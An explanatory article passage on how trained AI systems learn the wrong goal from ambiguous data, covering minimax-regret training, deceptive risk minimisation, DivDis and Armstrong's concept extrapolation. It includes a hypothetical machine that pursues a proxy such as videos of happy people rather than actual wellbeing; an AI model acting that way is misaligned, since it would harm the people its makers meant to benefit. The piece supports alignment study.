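A second program, the adversary, chooses mazes to maximise the regret, and training minimises it in those mazes. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of nearly one point whenever the cheese is within reach but outside the corner, so the adversary selects those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available mazes.

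In practice, adversaries are less thorough. In two of the three environments, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1 per cent did. The best version, which also edited mazes and used the exact highest possible score in each, worked well even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But when it had to estimate that score in a harder task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

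If no training maze distinguished the goals, the method worked only when its edits could create one that did. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in those unusual mazes. To expose the smiley-face problem this way, an adversary would need to be able to draw a smiley face, and the reward for it would need to be zero. A fixed smile detector could not reliably provide that reward, because it might mistake the drawing for a smile.

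### Hiding a change from a detector

Some shortcuts can be detected because they change over time. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) keeps the training examples in the order they were collected and trains a network to describe each input by features that hide any change. A detector takes these descriptions in sequence, calculates the distance from each new one to the most similar description so far, and ranks that distance among the others. If nothing has changed, the ranks are random. The detector places imaginary bets against that randomness, and a large profit indicates a change. Training penalises both wrong answers and the detector's profit.

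In one experiment, each picture showed a red or green digit, and the label indicated whether the digit was small or large. The researcher made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time throughout training. Colour also agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time overall, but its agreement fell from 90 per cent in the first half of training to 60 per cent in the second.

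At test time, colour agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. Performance fell sharply with ordinary training but not with the new method, which did about as well as an older method that needed information about when the change occurred. In another experiment, slightly changing the colours of a table and bowl during training helped a simulated robot cope with a much larger change later.

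Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail. Training may include the wrong kind of changes, so a robot trained with varying shades of blue and green still fails when the amount of red changes. The detector may be too weak to pick up a change. And there may be no description that hides the change and is still useful.

The method would not help with the labelled HappyFaces pictures, because the word matches the expression throughout. It also assumes that the trainers want the feature that stays the same. If smiles gradually changed while the printed words did not, hiding the change would favour the words.

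### What someone has to supply

| Method | What training requires | Where the intended answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis and ACE | Unlabelled conflict examples | A person's answers about pictures on which the heads disagree |
| Worst-group training | Labelled conflict examples and the group of each picture | The labels |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set of labelled pictures | The labels |
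| Minimax regret | A way to create situations that distinguish the goals | A reward that is correct in those situations |
| Deceptive risk minimisation | Ordered examples in which the shortcut changes | The assumption that the stable feature is the intended one |

Every method needs some information beyond the original labels, though it can be a small amount. Unlabelled pictures are often cheap, and a company can collect them while its classifier is in use. DivDis is attractive because it uses such pictures and doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut beforehand.

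A person or a system still has to produce the conflict example. If the unlabelled pictures are all photographs, DivDis does not train its heads to disagree about drawings. Both heads might accept a smiley face, and the system would not ask anyone about it because they agree. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag the first drawing that arrives, but by then a powerful system could already have made the drawing itself. Aligned AI says it wants a system to detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or from one that it only predicts, but its published HappyFaces results depend on a whole set of unlabelled pictures.

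### Concept extrapolation

The HappyFaces test came out of a broader programme led by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, argues that most human concepts refer to features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, the old concept no longer applies cleanly, a problem the paper calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

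The main example is death. People once defined it by the heart stopping, because the person then always became permanently unresponsive and their brain decayed. Surgeons later learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who would be awake and walking the next day. People generally moved to a definition based on the brain, and they might have to change it again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

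The example is a good argument for revising concepts, but "as much of its meaning as possible" does not specify which part of the meaning to preserve. Armstrong accepts that there may be several answers. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he said that the old idea of temperature has two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how heat feels. He warned that examples from physics can mislead because the concepts in them tend to have one clear successor.

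He also explained why a program can't list all the candidates. In pictures of a zero above another zero, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible features. The unlabelled pictures determine which distinctions matter. If they show a zero above a one, the program needs to separate top from bottom, and if they show digits with mismatched halves, it needs to separate left from right.

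Armstrong has a more hopeful conjecture that applies to the smiley face example. Suppose a machine learns its goal from videos of happy and unhappy people. The best-fitting hypothesis is that the goal concerns the videos themselves, which might lead the machine to fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong thinks that if the machine has a good model of the world, one of the next simplest hypotheses would concern the actual people, and that its makers could rule out the hypothesis about videos fairly easily. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

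The conjecture is plausible for a machine that already knows a great deal about people. If it holds, such a machine would narrow the choice to a few sensible candidates, which would be real progress. But ruling out videos would not separate "people who look happy" from "people who are happy", because both are about actual people.

Armstrong's attempt at a mathematical theory does not settle how often the approach would work. He said it was easy to construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, usually because there are too many options and a bad choice does too much damage. In his view, no theory shows that the approach must succeed or must fail, so only experiments can show how hard it is. He cited historical examples of success, including the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That change took people more than a century of argument,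 and it is hard to know what a machine should have concluded halfway through.

### The limits of asking a person

One answer can replace many labels if the system has already narrowed the possibilities. Suppose ten yes-or-no features always match in training, so that every example has all ten or none. The labels then cover only two of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and a system that assumed nothing else would need an answer for each of the other 1,022. If it knew that the trainers had meant exactly one of the ten features, four well-chosen questions would be enough.

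That assumption may be wrong. Suppose a person says that a smiling face marked SAD in HappyFaces counts as positive. This rules out the word classifier, but it leaves both "smiling" and "smiling or marked HAPPY" possible. A system with only two heads would stop there and keep the expression classifier. To confirm that choice, it would also need to ask about an unsmiling face marked HAPPY.

The person also has to understand the case. A photograph of a smile marked SAD is easy to judge, but a plan to alter the human brain is not, and the person's answer may depend on how the system describes the plan. In the robot experiments by Singh and colleagues, the person could see from a picture whether the cloth covered the box. When nobody can tell by looking, asking more questions will not help unless someone also finds a way to check the answers.

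Sometimes people understand the case and still disagree. If a system had asked whether withdrawing Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder, the answer would have depended on whom it asked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as undecided in rare cases and still encourage safe behaviour. A machine sorting photographs can set a disputed picture aside, but a hospital could not do the same with Schiavo's case, because keeping her alive while people argued was what one side wanted.
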